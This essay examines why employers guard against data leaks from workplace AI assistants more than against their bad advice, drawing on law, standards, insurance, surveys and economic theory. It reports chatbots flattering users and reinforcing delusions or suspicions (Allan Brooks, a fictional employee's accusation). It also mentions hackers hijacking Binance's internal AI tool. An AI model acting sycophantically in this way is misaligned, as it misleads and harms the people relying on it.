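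Harmful reinforcement at work has barely reached the courts. Canadian Lawyer's *AI psychosis prompts calls for workplace accommodations* describes Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto who wrote 90,000 words to ChatGPT over three weeks in 2025. He came to believe he had found a formula that could break the encryption protecting global payments. Randy Ai, a lawyer who represents him in an employment matter, argues that disability law should require Ontario employers who push staff to use AI to accommodate workers prone to such delusions. He knew of no lawsuit that made this argument. If the argument succeeded, a vulnerable employee could avoid the tool, but the employer still wouldn't have to check the tool's responses to everyone else.

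### Companion-chatbot laws and the exclusion for business tools

Some recent laws regulate how a chatbot responds to a person in trouble. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. An operator must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, the operator must also report each year how many referrals it made.

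A user injured by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed sum lets the user claim without putting a dollar value on the injury. California thus requires a yearly count of this kind of harm and sets minimum damages for it, much as breach laws set a deadline for reporting leaks and specify who must be notified.

The same law excludes a bot "used only for customer service, a business' operational purposes, productivity and analysis", or for internal research or technical help. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) more plainly excludes any system "used by a business entity solely for internal purposes or employee productivity", and it defines a user as somebody who uses the companion for personal purposes. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and is enforced by the state's attorney general, according to Mondaq.

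The words "only" and "solely" leave some room for argument. Marta's employer provided its assistant for drafting and summarising, but she asked it whether her colleagues were plotting. An employer that tolerates such chats can't easily argue that the tool serves only business purposes. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that the state's definition might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with harmless purposes.

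The argument would probably fail in New York, where a system counts as a companion only if it also asks users unprompted questions about emotions. Few office assistants are built to do this. New York separately excludes systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency.

Another bill, published by the New York State Senate, would exempt efficiency and research tools only if they can't respond on topics outside their purpose. It appears to exempt systems that businesses use internally without that condition. Under that wording, an office assistant could discuss any topic with an employee and remain exempt.

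California passed another chatbot law in September 2026, but it concerns children. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

### What the EU AI Act asks of employers

The EU AI Act originally required every employer that deploys AI to ensure that its staff had enough AI literacy, roughly the knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in late July 2026, softened this requirement. An employer must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The law firm Cooley describes this as a shift towards the Commission and member states, which will support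 the work, but the amended article keeps the duty on providers and deployers.

Good training might lead a payroll clerk to double-check a filing date. But an employer can comply by running the training, without reading any of the assistant's answers.

Heavier duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment decisions. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it on them. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider.

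The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents comes closest to a breach-notification rule for bad output. It is narrow, though, because a serious incident means an event such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations, so a late tax filing doesn't count. An assistant that drafts letters isn't high-risk merely because people use it in an office, but it might become high-risk if a manager used it to rank job applicants.

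The 2026 amendments also postponed these duties for employers that use AI for employment decisions, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then will be exempt from the high-risk requirements unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. EU law therefore includes a duty to monitor some AI output at work, but nobody can enforce it yet.

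### Bad output in four standards

Most technical standards, by contrast, name bad output as a risk. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024), a voluntary guide, lists twelve risks. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of software security specialists, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, last revised for 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI, and organisations can be certified as meeting it. AIUC-1 (2025) covers AI agents, meaning assistants that also carry out tasks. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that works on insuring these agents.

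The table sorts the main headings of each standard by subject. Some headings could fit in two columns, so another reader might place one or two of them differently.

| Standard | Data or access | Wrong or harmful output | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST profile, 12 risks | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| OWASP 2025 list, 10 risks | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 9 groups of controls | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| AIUC-1, 6 areas | 2 | 3 | 1 |

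The risks in NIST's profile include "confabulation", its word for false statements a model makes confidently. Another, "human-AI configuration", covers people who rely too heavily on a system or become emotionally entangled with it. An employer that read the profile in 2024 would have found something close to harmful reinforcement.

OWASP's list, by contrast, gives more weight to security than to wrong answers, as one would expect from security specialists. Only one entry, "misinformation" in ninth place, is about wrong answers. "Improper output handling" refers to software that passes a model's output to another program without checking it, for instance by running it as code. The other entries outside data and access mostly describe attacks and weak components, some of which could corrupt an answer.

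ISO/IEC 42001 scores zero for output because its controls govern the organisation, including its policies, responsibilities and suppliers. One group of controls requires an organisation to assess how its AI affects people, which could include the effects of bad advice, and another covers testing and monitoring.

The standards differ less on points an auditor can settle with a yes or no. An auditor can ask whether an assistant's hidden instructions contain a password, whether the assistant has permission to delete files it only needs to read, and whether anyone has capped its usage. These questions cover much of "system prompt leakage", "excessive agency" and "unbounded consumption" on OWASP's list.

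An auditor cannot establish whether an assistant's advice is right by asking one question, because every assistant is sometimes wrong. The auditor would need a sample of answers, someone competent to judge them and an error rate the employer had agreed to tolerate. Some data risks are just as hard to audit. NIST's privacy entry, for example, includes the danger that a model will infer sensitive facts about people, which an auditor could not rule out with one question.

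Standards avoid the problem by auditing procedure. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can check that an impact assessment exists and that somebody keeps it up to date. AIUC-1 calls for outside testing for hallucinations, meaning false output, and an auditor can likewise check whether a test took place. Such tests may well improve an assistant, but they are better suited to invented facts than to Marta's chat, where the assistant endorsed a suspicion she had brought to it. An employer could pass the audit with an assistant that did this every day.

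### Insurers and AI claims

Insurers could encourage employers to check AI advice by charging lower premiums to those that do, but in 2026 many seemed more interested in avoiding the risk.

AI exclusions spread quickly through business liability insurance. In November 2025, Ryan, Vance and Boley (2025) wrote in *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims* that some insurers had begun to exclude AI, particularly from professional liability policies. They couldn't yet tell how far this had spread to commercial general liability, the ordinary cover businesses buy against claims for injury and damage. By September 2026, thousands of general liability policies carried a standard exclusion for generative AI, according to Rosanes (2026) in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. (This ISO is the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording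 and is unrelated to ISO/IEC 42001.) Two months later, Lucas (2026) found in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, and warned that most clients hadn't checked.

Insurance policies that don't mention AI are also a problem. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a report warning that this omission could lead to disputes over cyber, professional and third-party claims. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

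General liability cover is poorly suited to harmful reinforcement, even without an exclusion. Ryan and colleagues explain that the policy normally pays only for property damage or "bodily injury". Some courts count emotional distress as bodily injury, especially when it brings physical symptoms or needs treatment, while others require evidence of physical impact or a medical diagnosis. A user hospitalised with delusions might qualify, but Marta almost certainly wouldn't, because she has only lost her manager's trust.

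A general liability policy may also exclude the advice if it counts as a professional service. The claim would then fall under professional liability cover, where insurers were already adding AI exclusions.

The effect of AI insurance exclusions on employers' behaviour is unclear. An insurer that excludes AI claims has little reason to ask how a customer checks its assistant's answers. But an employer without cover must pay claims over bad advice itself, which should give it more reason to check, if it has noticed the exclusion.

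### Does the law cause the imbalance?

The large difference in legal enforcement between leaks and bad advice may help explain why employers focus on controlling leaks. A leak of personal data can oblige an employer to contact a regulator within three days, whereas an employer usually owes nothing in court for bad advice until somebody proves that the advice led to a loss. Ignorance of the risks from bad advice is a poor explanation, since NIST's profile lists more risks from output than from data. The profile is voluntary, however, and no regulator fines an employer for ignoring it.

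Breach law can't fully explain these controls, because employers also use them to protect secrets other than personal data. Microsoft's labels and blocking rules work just as well on board papers as on customer records. No regulator sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a leaked coating recipe, but employers have their own reasons to keep one from competitors.

Companies also have their own reasons to want good advice, since they pay for the second warehouse if demand doesn't double. Both leaks and bad advice would hurt a company, yet it has much better tools against leaks, which suggests that the law is only part of the cause.

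What can be measured may also shape the law. A legislature can set a deadline for reporting a leak because someone can discover and date it, and DLP software works for much the same reason. The duties that cover bad output also concern things that people can identify or count. Judges punish citations to cases that don't exist, and California asks operators of companion chatbots to count crisis referrals. Before requiring employers to report harmful advice, such as an assistant's flattering memo about a warehouse, a legislature would have to define what they should count.

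## What surveys and incident records show

Surveys have the same problem as laws, because somebody has to decide in advance which harms a company can report. Security leaders put leaks first when surveyed about security, but companies surveyed about AI in general more often report wrong answers from AI.

### What worries security leaders

The best evidence for a focus on leaks comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), produced with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services. Between August and October 2025, the Forum gathered 804 usable responses from 92 countries. The respondents included 105 chief executives and 316 chief information security officers, who are responsible for protecting an organisation's systems and data. The rest were other executives, officials and academics.

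The Forum asked respondents which cybersecurity issues related to generative AI concerned them most. Data leaks came first with 34%, ahead of attackers' growing capabilities with 29%. A year earlier, 22% had chosen leaks and 47% had chosen attackers' capabilities.

Respondents could choose from six answers. The other four were the technical security of AI systems, the complexity of security governance, weaknesses in the software supply chain, and legal concerns about intellectual property and liability. The list didn't include bad advice, which is reasonable in a survey about cybersecurity, but it means the 34% can't show whether leaks worry executives more than bad advice does.

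According to the World Economic Forum, 30% of the 105 chief executives chose leaks and 28% chose attackers' capabilities, a difference of about two people.

Some press coverage reported concern about data leaks as actual leaks. ITPro's *Supply chain and AI security in the spotlight for cyber leaders* (2026) reported that just over a third of respondents had experienced data leaks linked to generative AI. But the survey question was about concern, so a respondent could choose leaks without having had one.

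Cybersecurity Dive reports that 44% of respondents to a KPMG survey named cybersecurity and employee misuse as their most serious AI problems. "Misuse" might include acting on reckless advice from an AI tool, but the figure doesn't separate that from pasting a customer list into one.

In the World Economic Forum's survey, the share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% to 64% in a year, although only 40% repeat the assessment periodically. The survey had no matching question about whether organisations assess the quality of the tools' answers.

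### What companies say has gone wrong

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) gives a very different picture. McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed 1,993 people at all levels of their organisations in June and July 2025. It asked the 1,753 whose organisations regularly used AI which negative consequences of AI use those organisations had experienced in the past year.

Of the organisations surveyed, 51% reported at least one problem. Inaccuracy was the most common, at 30%, followed by explainability, meaning difficulty in working out how an AI system reached its result, at 14%. Cybersecurity problems were reported by 10%, and IDM's *McKinsey* gives the same figure. Some leaks may have been counted under privacy, a separate category, but privacy ranked below explainability. Even if no organisation reported both privacy and cybersecurity problems, the two together would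 therefore be less common than inaccuracy.

Companies also say they are doing something about wrong answers. The table compares the main results.

| Survey and question | Inaccuracy | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, April 2023: working to reduce the risk | 32% | 38% |
| McKinsey, mid-2025: working to reduce the risk | 54% | 51% |
| McKinsey, mid-2025: experienced harm from it | 30% | 10% |
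| McKinsey trust survey, winter 2025–26: consider the risk relevant | 74% | 72% |
| McKinsey trust survey, winter 2025–26: actively reducing it | 71% | 61% |

*Investing in generative AI is a balance between risk and reward*, in FM magazine, gives McKinsey's 2023 figures. Respondents already named inaccuracy as a risk more often than cybersecurity, but fewer were working to reduce it. The idea that companies neglect wrong answers therefore fitted McKinsey's data better in 2023 than it does now. The comparison is rough because the 2023 question was about generative AI and the 2025 question covered all AI.

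The most recent figures come from McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations. The respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of data about AI, gives the fuller breakdown. The share of companies that consider a risk relevant exceeded the share actively reducing it by 3 percentage points for inaccuracy, 11 for cybersecurity and 10 for personal privacy. By their own account, companies have more left to do about security and privacy than about wrong answers.

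These answers count against the claim that companies control leaks and ignore advice, but they are less informative than they look. "Working to reduce" inaccuracy could mean running tests or just telling staff in a handbook to double-check. "Inaccuracy" could refer to a faulty sales forecast or fraud detector as easily as to an assistant's advice. A survey of people at all levels could also undercount leaks, because colleagues complain to each other about wrong answers, while only the security team and the lawyers may know about a leak.

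The surveys contain even less about harmful reinforcement. McKinsey's 2025 list had fourteen kinds of risk, including political stability and environmental impact, but nothing about an assistant that encourages a bad plan. The manager who spent weeks building a case for a second warehouse would have nothing to report until demand failed to double. He might then tick "inaccuracy", provided he blamed the assistant.

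*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a newer McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June 2026, found that half thought AI helped them make better decisions. This may well be true, but they were judging their own decisions. A manager whose assistant had just strengthened his case would probably say the same. The report lists the risks that companies were working to reduce but gives no new figures for harm experienced, so the 2025 results remain McKinsey's latest on that point.

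### Eight per cent or fifty-one

In the trust survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, while 51% of respondents to McKinsey's general survey reported a negative consequence. The samples differ, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. Stanford HAI cites the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which requires harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If an assistant gave a payroll clerk the wrong filing date, her employer could reasonably report a negative consequence in one survey and no incident in the other.

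The survey question closest to harmful advice went to security staff. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* covers a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, in which two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had steered them wrong at least once in the past year. One wrote that colleagues treat their AI as "a digital intern" and check its work. The result doesn't show how often the guidance was right or the consequences of the mistakes. The respondents also had the training to notice a wrong diagnosis, which Marta lacked.

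Who runs AI governance may matter as much as what worries executives. In the trust survey, information security was the department most often in charge, at 21% of organisations, followed by risk and compliance at 19%. 60% of organisations said the GDPR influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and 43% said the EU AI Act did. A company can therefore regard inaccuracy as its main AI risk while leaving AI governance to people whose training and legal duties concern data.

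### The price of a breach

Estimates of what leaks cost come mostly from IBM, which sells security products and publishes an annual study with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM (2026) put the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, up from $4.44 million in IBM (2025).

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a breach. The study can therefore estimate what a breach costs, but not how likely one is. An employer deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know both.

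Only part of the cost relates to workplace assistants. IBM reports an average cost of $6 million for "AI-enabled" breaches, which made up a quarter of malicious ones. In these breaches the attackers used AI, mostly to impersonate people with deepfakes or to produce malware, so the figure doesn't cover employees who paste customer records into a chatbot. A more relevant figure is the share of organisations that reported a breach targeting their AI models or applications, which rose from 13% in 2025 to more than 20% in 2026.

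IBM also reported in 2025 that 97% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. About 78 of the 600 organisations in that year's sample (13%) had such a breach, so the 97% represents about 76 organisations. The result is still lopsided, but it doesn't prove that better controls would have prevented the breaches, because companies that neglect access controls may neglect other precautions too.

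Access controls on AI are less common than vendors' long feature lists might suggest. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, an analysis of the 2026 study, notes that only 40% of the breached organisations applied access controls to their AI models and data. Identity and access management, which covers who can log in and what they can open, was associated with breach costs about $226,000 below the average. That difference is less than 5% of the average breach cost, and the study doesn't establish that the controls caused it.

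IBM's study has no counterpart for bad advice, so an employer can't look up which harm costs more. A hypothetical example shows that either could. Suppose an employer with 5,000 staff has a one-in-twenty chance each year of a breach at IBM's average cost. Its expected loss is $249,500 a year, or about $50 per employee. If an hour of staff time costs $50, bad advice that wasted one hour per employee each year would cost about the same.

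The employer might still be right to spend more on preventing the breach. It would barely notice 5,000 wasted hours spread over a year, whereas a single very large theft could ruin it.

### Sensitive prompts and unapproved tools

Harmonic Security, which sells software to stop staff from giving sensitive data to AI tools, reported in 2025 that it had examined a million prompts and 20,000 uploaded files and found sensitive data in 4.4% of the prompts and 22% of the files. The higher rate in files makes it more worrying that Microsoft's prompt check doesn't scan uploaded files.

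The count measures exposure. It doesn't show that anyone misused the data, or even that an unauthorised person saw it. If an employee uploads a contract to a tool the employer has approved for contracts, the file is sensitive but nothing has leaked. The result also depends on what Harmonic chose to call sensitive, and Harmonic has a commercial reason to define that broadly because it sells the remedy. Even so, the problem would not be trivial if the 4.4% figure were far too high. If only one in a hundred of those prompts were a real leak, there would still be 440 leaks in every million prompts.

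Shadow AI, the use of AI tools the employer hasn't approved, makes the total harder to know because the employer's software and logs may miss it. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* found that 63% of the organisations in its sample had no policies for managing AI or preventing shadow AI. Heavy use of shadow AI was associated with an extra $670,000 in breach costs.

Shadow AI is also turning up in more breaches. ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more* reports that 20% of IBM's 2025 sample had suffered a breach involving it. Callahan's *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches* gives the 2026 figure as 43%. Some of the rise may come from investigators now knowing to look for it, and the two samples contain different organisations. But companies that focus their leak controls on approved assistants are probably missing a large part of the risk.

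Employees may also get bad advice from unapproved tools, and a check on the company's own assistant would miss that too. Shadow AI is therefore a reason to give staff an approved tool they want to use, whether the employer worries more about leaks or bad advice.

### The incidents on record

The largest recent failure of access control involving a company's own AI was the theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, 2026) reports that hackers stole about $6.3 billion in late October 2026 and that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

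How much of the loss was due to the tool is debatable. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The hackers might have found another way in. But the theft cost more than 1,200 times as much as IBM's average breach, and it is a good argument for strictly limiting what an internal AI tool can do. The case it makes for software that scans prompts for card numbers is weaker, because such software would presumably have made no difference.

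The sums in official records of bad advice are much smaller, partly because courts and tribunals tend to deal with errors that are easy to prove. The table compares the Binance theft with four cases already described.

| Incident | What went wrong | Who put it on record | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance theft | Hackers took over an internal AI tool | Binance and the FBI | About $6.3 billion, with an unknown share due to the tool |
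| Dutch telecoms worker's customer file | An employee entered addresses into a chatbot | The data protection authority | No figure |
| Invented citations in three US court filings | A lawyer relied on false output | A federal judge | Up to $10,000 in legal costs |
| Moffatt's bereavement fare | A chatbot misstated a refund policy | A tribunal | C$812.02 |
| Allan Brooks's encryption formula | A chatbot encouraged a delusion | The legal press | No figure |

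The difference between the two sums doesn't show how much worse leaks are than bad advice, because the cases became famous for different reasons. The Binance theft drew attention for its size and Moffatt's case for its legal reasoning. Moffatt's loss is known to the cent because he went to a tribunal over it. Larger losses from bad advice may go unreported, since an executive who lost a fortune by following an assistant's advice might prefer to blame the market.

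There is little public evidence of harmful reinforcement at work. Brooks's formula had nothing to do with his job as a corporate recruiter. Sharma and colleagues found people who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, but they studied consumer conversations and couldn't see what happened in workplaces.

Counting AI-written grievances wouldn't measure the harm either. If Marta turned her accusation into a formal grievance, the personnel department would receive a polished letter naming two colleagues and describing a pattern of behaviour. It might guess from the style that AI had helped, but it normally wouldn't see the chat, so it couldn't tell whether the assistant had talked her into complaining or had only improved the wording of a complaint she was determined to make. An employee with a justified grievance might send a very similar letter.

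Public databases of AI incidents do little to fill this gap. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025. The OECD's tracker, which draws on news stories, recorded 435 in a single month. Stanford HAI's examples include the chatbot Grok praising Hitler on X, deepfakes of a Chinese actor, and fake copies of a bankrupt retailer's website. Strangers could see all of these, but a private chat about a warehouse is unlikely to reach a journalist unless it ends in a lawsuit.

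Public records capture leaks more reliably than bad advice because breach laws can require a company to report a leak even if nobody loses money. Suppose companies suffer 100 leaks and 100 equally costly cases of bad advice. If reporting duties reveal 50 of the leaks, while lawsuits and news stories reveal two of the cases of bad advice, leaks will appear 25 times as common in the public record.

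The leak record has gaps of its own, as in Eindhoven, because an organisation can't report a paste it never saw.

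## Theories of why companies control what they can count

Someone at Marta's company will probably have to answer for the 400 customer records she pasted into the assistant, but that is much less likely for the accusation the assistant drafted later in the same chat. Economists have studied similar gaps in schools, factories and repair shops. Their explanations differ on whether the employer is making a mistake and what would change its behaviour.

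### One team, two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should reward someone with several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

A company's AI team can face the same choice. Let *a* be the effort it puts into preventing leaks and *b* the effort it puts into checking advice. The team gets credit at a rate of α for each unit of *a* and β for each unit of *b*. The credit could be a bonus, but it could also be praise or a bigger budget. Effort also has a cost to the team, C(*a* + *b*), which depends only on the total and rises faster as the total grows. The team chooses *a* and *b* to maximise

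α*a* + β*b* − C(*a* + *b*).

If the team moves one hour from advice to leaks, it gains α and loses β, while its total effort, and so the burden of that effort, stays the same. If α is even slightly larger than β, the team benefits from every such move, so it ends up spending no time on advice. Raising α further makes it work harder on leaks but doesn't increase its effort on advice.

An employer could create this problem while trying to set sensible rewards. When a measure is noisy, a worker's reward depends partly on luck, and a cautious worker wants compensation for that risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that if two tasks don't compete for the worker's attention, the best reward rate for each is B / (1 + *rc*σ²), where B is the value of an extra unit of effort to the employer, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *c* is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the variance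 of the measurement error.

Suppose an extra unit of effort is worth 10 on either task, but *rc*σ² is 0.25 for leaks and 4 for advice. The formula gives a rate of 8 for leaks and 2 for advice. Those rates would be fine if a different person did each task, but a single team that can divide its hours between the tasks would spend them all on leaks and leave the advice unchecked.

A made-up example shows what a company loses by favouring leaks. A team has ten days to divide between preventing leaks and preventing harmful advice. The *n*th day on leaks is worth 10 − *n* to the company, and the *n*th day on advice is worth 8 − *n*.

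| Day spent on the task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if spent on leaks | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value if spent on advice | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The best plan is six days on leaks, worth 39, and four on advice, worth 22, for a total of 61. The last day on each task adds 4, and an extra day on either would add only 3.

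A team that gets credit only for preventing leaks spends all ten days on that work, which is worth 45. The tenth day adds nothing, but a day on advice would earn the team no credit either. The total value is 16 lower than under the best plan, a loss of about a quarter. But the value of leak prevention is 45 instead of 39, so a manager who sees only the leak figures would conclude that the team had improved.

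### Weaker rewards, separate teams and simple bans

One remedy is to weaken the reward for the task that is easy to measure. If the employer pays a fixed salary and gives no special credit for stopping leaks, α and β are both zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra reward and don't mind how they divide it, so the employer can ask for six days on leaks and four on advice.

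The drawback is that the team may work less. If it works seven days instead of ten, the best split is worth 48, which is still more than the 45 from rewarding leak prevention alone. If it works only six, the best split is worth 43, which is less.

Holmstrom and Milgrom go further for jobs that are worthless without the unmeasured part, concluding that a fixed payment is always best. They suggest this is why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, which might lead a builder to rush and neglect the details. This result doesn't apply to AI controls, because preventing leaks is still valuable when nobody checks the AI's advice.

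Another remedy is to give the two tasks to different people. The employer can then reward the leak team strongly without drawing anyone away from advice, and pay the advice team a salary. In the example, a leak team with six days and an advice team with four would produce the full 61.

Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up work. A factory worker can always trade care for speed, because both are part of making the same object. Preventing leaks and checking advice look easier to separate, since writing a rule that detects addresses and judging an answer about notice periods take different skills. But if senior managers judge teams by numbers, the same bias toward measurable work could reappear when they set the advice team's budget.

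Employers can also ban an activity outright, as when an office forbids personal phone calls because a limit of 2% of working hours would be hard to enforce. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the rigid rules of a bureaucracy can be the best response when an employer can't measure performance well. By the same reasoning, an employer that can't judge an assistant's answers might restrict what staff may use it for. Marta's employer allowed only drafting and summarising, so if she had followed the rule, she wouldn't have asked the assistant about her colleagues.

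Some evidence for the theory comes from how firms pay people in sales and fast food, though none of it concerns security teams. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchise owners kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay.

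The theory also describes what a well-informed employer should do, which is to avoid rewarding leak prevention so strongly that staff neglect the risk of harmful advice. It can therefore explain the imbalance only if employers have made a mistake or somebody else sets α, the strength of the incentive. The GDPR makes the second possibility quite plausible, because an employer can reduce its own bonuses but not a fine of 2% of its turnover.

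### Advice as a credence good

The multitask model assumes that some work is hard to measure, and research on credence goods helps explain why this is true of advice. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term for goods whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast these with clothes, which buyers can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge after drinking.

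Car repairs are a standard example. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones needed replacing, so a driver with good brakes still can't tell whether the repair was necessary. A bad outcome can also mislead, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up.

A payroll clerk who gets the wrong filing date from an assistant will find out when the penalty arrives, but a manager advised to open a second warehouse may never learn whether the advice was good. If demand doubles, he will think the assistant helped him make a good decision, even though it never looked at the sales figures. If demand doesn't double, he can blame the market. The employer knows even less, because it pays for the assistant but doesn't normally see the answers.

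Protection against leaks is also partly a credence good. A company that buys DLP software and then has a quiet year can't be sure whether the software stopped the leaks or there were none to stop. But the software counts the prompts it blocks, and a security chief can show that count to the board. Some of those prompts may have been harmless, and the count leaves out every leak the software missed, so it can make protection look more measurable than it is.

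Buyers may have good reason to pay for advice they can't judge. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studies a simple market for expert services. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one. An expensive treatment solves either problem, while a cheap one solves only the small problem. A buyer whose problem is solved gets 10 points minus the price, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6 points.

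With no rules to protect buyers, a purely selfish seller always gives the cheap treatment, and competition pushes its price down to 3. Half the buyers gain 7 points and the other half lose 3, for an average gain of 2. That is more than the 1.6 they would get by not taking part, so buyers should still take part, even though they know that sellers won't solve the big problems. An employer might similarly decide that an assistant is worth its subscription on average, without knowing which answers are bad.

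Erlei then ran this market with people and language models as buyers and sellers. Requiring sellers to charge only for the treatment they gave didn't make the market more efficient, but requiring them to solve the buyer's problem did. When language models played both roles, no transaction succeeded without the second requirement.

The experiment is more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how a workplace assistant behaves, because Erlei's AI sellers could profit from cheating, whereas Copilot gains nothing by giving Marta a bad answer. An audit log resembles the rule that made treatments visible, because it shows what the assistant answered but not whether a different answer was needed. It also leaves the loss with whoever relied on the answer. If the analogy holds, making someone responsible for the results will improve advice more than keeping better records of chats.

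### Who pays for a bad answer

The consequences of a serious leak tend to reach the top of a company. The regulator writes to the company as a whole, and the board will probably ask the head of security to explain. The harm from bad advice is spread across departments and individual employees. Payroll may pay a penalty for a late filing, another department may lose a customer, or an employee may lose her manager's trust.

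This could leave a worthwhile check unfunded. Suppose a check on the assistant's advice would cost $40,000 a year and save each of twenty departments $5,000. The company would gain $60,000 overall, but no department would spend $40,000 to save $5,000. The head of security could pay for the check but would see none of the savings.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also supports giving each task a single owner. When two people share a task, both bear the risk that its results will be mismeasured. If one takes it over entirely, the same work gets done and only one bears that risk. Their proof assumes that tasks are small enough to reassign freely. In practice, when IT, legal, personnel and every line manager share responsibility for an assistant's advice, each can reasonably assume that another is checking it.

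If missing ownership is the main problem, naming an owner should lead to more checks even when the advice is as hard to judge as before. This can happen with human advice, as US brokerage firms show. *3110. Supervision*, a rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees these firms, gives each firm final responsibility for supervising its staff. The firm must assign every registered employee to a qualified supervisor. Its procedures must also require a registered principal, a type of licensed supervisor, to review correspondence and relevant internal messages and record the review in writing.

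The rule also deals with the multitask problem. Supervisors normally may not supervise their own work, and the people they supervise may not set their pay. A firm too small to arrange this has to document why.

A supervisor who reviews an email recommending a fund makes much the same judgement as someone who audits an AI assistant's answers. Brokerage firms have to organise such reviews even though the quality of advice is hard to measure, so this difficulty can't fully explain why companies leave advice unchecked. It may still affect how well they check it, because an examiner can easily confirm that a supervisor signed off on an email, but not that the supervisor thought hard about it.

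### The case for putting leaks first

Employers may be right to concentrate on leaks. A leak can be sudden, very large and impossible to reverse. Bad advice usually does damage more slowly, and a person can reject it before acting on it. Employers also hire people for their judgement, and perhaps should not supervise every conversation that informs it. Leak controls may also work better, so that a dollar spent on them prevents more harm.

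The point about effectiveness is the strongest. An employer should compare how much loss each control prevents, which may differ greatly from how much loss each problem causes. Suppose leaks cost a company $300,000 a year and bad advice costs it $600,000. For $100,000, it can buy software that prevents half the leak losses, saving $150,000. For the same price, it can run a check on advice that prevents a tenth of the losses from bad advice, saving $60,000. The company should buy the leak software and skip the advice check, even though bad advice costs it twice as much.

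On this view, companies can be rational to control what they can count, because harms that software can recognise are easier to stop. But this conclusion depends on numbers that few employers are likely to have. If the advice check prevented a quarter of the losses instead of a tenth, it would save $150,000 and be as good a purchase as the leak software. An employer that has never examined a sample of answers can't know which fraction is closer. The argument may justify spending more on preventing leaks, but it doesn't excuse employers from finding out what bad advice costs.

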